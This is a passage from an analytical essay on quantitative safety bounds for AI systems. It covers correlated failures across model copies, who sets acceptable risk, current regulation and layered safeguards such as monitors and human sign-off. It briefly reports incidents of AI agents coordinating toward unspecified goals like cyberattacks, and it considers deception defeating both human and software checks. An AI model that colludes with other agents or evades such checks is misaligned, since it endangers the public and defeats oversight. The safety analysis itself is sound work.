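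Separate limits remove the need to weigh one large disaster against many small ones in a single sum. This is especially useful for human extinction, because people disagree about how to count the loss of future generations. But the specification still has to identify which failures could become catastrophic, and evidence that a system meets the lowest limits is the hardest to obtain.

### Many runs and shared flaws

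A failure risk of one in a million per run gives 1,000 expected failures in a billion runs. This average is the same whether or not the failures are independent, but correlated failures can happen all at once instead of one at a time.

Suppose 1,000 copies of an AI system each control part of a power grid, and each fails with probability 0.001 per year. The grid can withstand at most nine failures in a year.

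| How the copies fail | Expected failures per year | Chance that at least one fails | Chance that ten or more fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 1 | 63 percent | about 1 in 10 million |
| All together or not at all | 1 | 0.1 percent | 1 in 1,000 |

The bound for each copy is the same, but the chance of a grid collapse differs by a factor of about 10,000. Even if only 1 percent of each copy's risk comes from a flaw that makes all of them fail together, that flaw alone creates a one in 100,000 chance of collapse per year.

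Copies of one model have the same weights, so they can fail on the same inputs. Using different models may help, but engineers can multiply their failure probabilities only if the failures are independent. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of a program written separately to the same specification. In a million tests, different versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the very low rates required. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 runs, independence would give a joint rate of one in 10 billion, and confirming that the actual rate is no higher would take about 30 billion runs.

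AI agents can also fail together because they communicate. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* describes incidents in 2026 in which agents coordinated toward goals nobody had specified, such as launching cyberattacks. A bound derived for one agent acting alone doesn't cover this behavior, so the bound must apply to the whole group, including the messages its members exchange.

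### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

Mathematics can show whether a system meets a limit on failure probability, but people have to choose the limit. Britain's Health and Safety Executive regards a risk of death of about one in a million per year as broadly acceptable for an individual. Across eight billion people, that is 8,000 expected deaths per year, and the actual number may be close to this if the deaths are independent. If the hazard is human extinction, the same individual risk means a one in a million chance each year that everyone dies, or about one in 10,000 over a century. A limit designed for individual accidents is therefore not enough to decide what extinction risk is acceptable.

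The people who would profit from a system may also accept more risk than the people it endangers would. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that societies should ideally set risk limits through collective deliberation. For catastrophes that cross borders, it is unclear which country's institutions should decide.

In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark argues that developing human-level general AI without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, just as selling drugs without them is. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung more cautiously suggest that companies define acceptable levels of risk but base most decisions on what a model can do, because risk estimates are still unreliable.

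Current rules are closer to this second proposal. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but it sets no maximum probability of catastrophe. Companies that sign the EU's 2025 Code of Practice agree to estimate the probability and severity of harm and to write their own criteria for acceptable risk. The estimates may be qualitative. California's 2025 law on frontier AI defines a catastrophe partly by its size, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in one incident. Large developers must publish how they assess such risks, but they set the thresholds themselves.

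Company frameworks also rely mainly on capability thresholds. Anthropic's original policy, for example, assigned its third safety level to models that substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed limited autonomous abilities. Such a threshold determines when a company must add safeguards but does not limit how often they may fail.

Public figures for the risk of an AI catastrophe are mostly expert judgments. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5 percent. This figure wasn't derived from a model or a sample of past events, so it has no error probability like the δ of a statistical bound. It also doesn't measure the risk from any particular system. Such estimates can help people decide how much caution is warranted, but a low one doesn't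 prove that a system is safe.

### What an adequate bound would require

Suppose a public authority allows all copies of an AI system together to cause a catastrophe with probability at most one in a million per year. If they make a billion runs a year and share the budget evenly, each run may carry a risk of only one in 10^15. A bound on the system would be adequate for this purpose if:

- the specification covered every serious way for the system to cause a catastrophe, or other safeguards controlled the rest;
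- the bound applied to the whole fleet, including shared flaws and coordination, for the full period;
- the chance of a catastrophe due to a mistake in the model, the data or the proof fit within the same budget;
- the authority had a legitimate claim to accept the risk on behalf of the people exposed to it.

The third condition is the hardest to meet. Even if a mistake led to catastrophe only one time in 1,000, the chance of a mistake would have to be below one in 1,000. Nobody has shown that a model of general-purpose AI and its effects on society is this reliable. A machine with one narrow function, such as a DNA synthesizer that must reject a fixed list of sequences, requires fewer assumptions, and engineers can check them more thoroughly. A bound can still be useful when it isn't sufficient, because a system that exceeds the permitted risk even under favorable assumptions should not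 be deployed.

Dalrymple and colleagues recommend several layers of protection around any bound. A monitor can compare observations with the world model and switch to a simpler backup controller when the two don't match. Developers can also approve a system for a limited period and require new verification before it continues. A shorter period is easier to analyze, but each renewal adds to the total risk. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) criticizes exaggerated claims for formal methods but supports combining several approaches.

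Following the example of aviation's ban on catastrophic single failures, designers can also require that no single AI decision be enough to cause irreversible harm. For example, a laboratory could require a person and a separate screening program to approve each DNA order. These checks protect against a wrong decision by the AI even if its failure rate has been greatly underestimated, but only if the same deception or software flaw can't defeat both.
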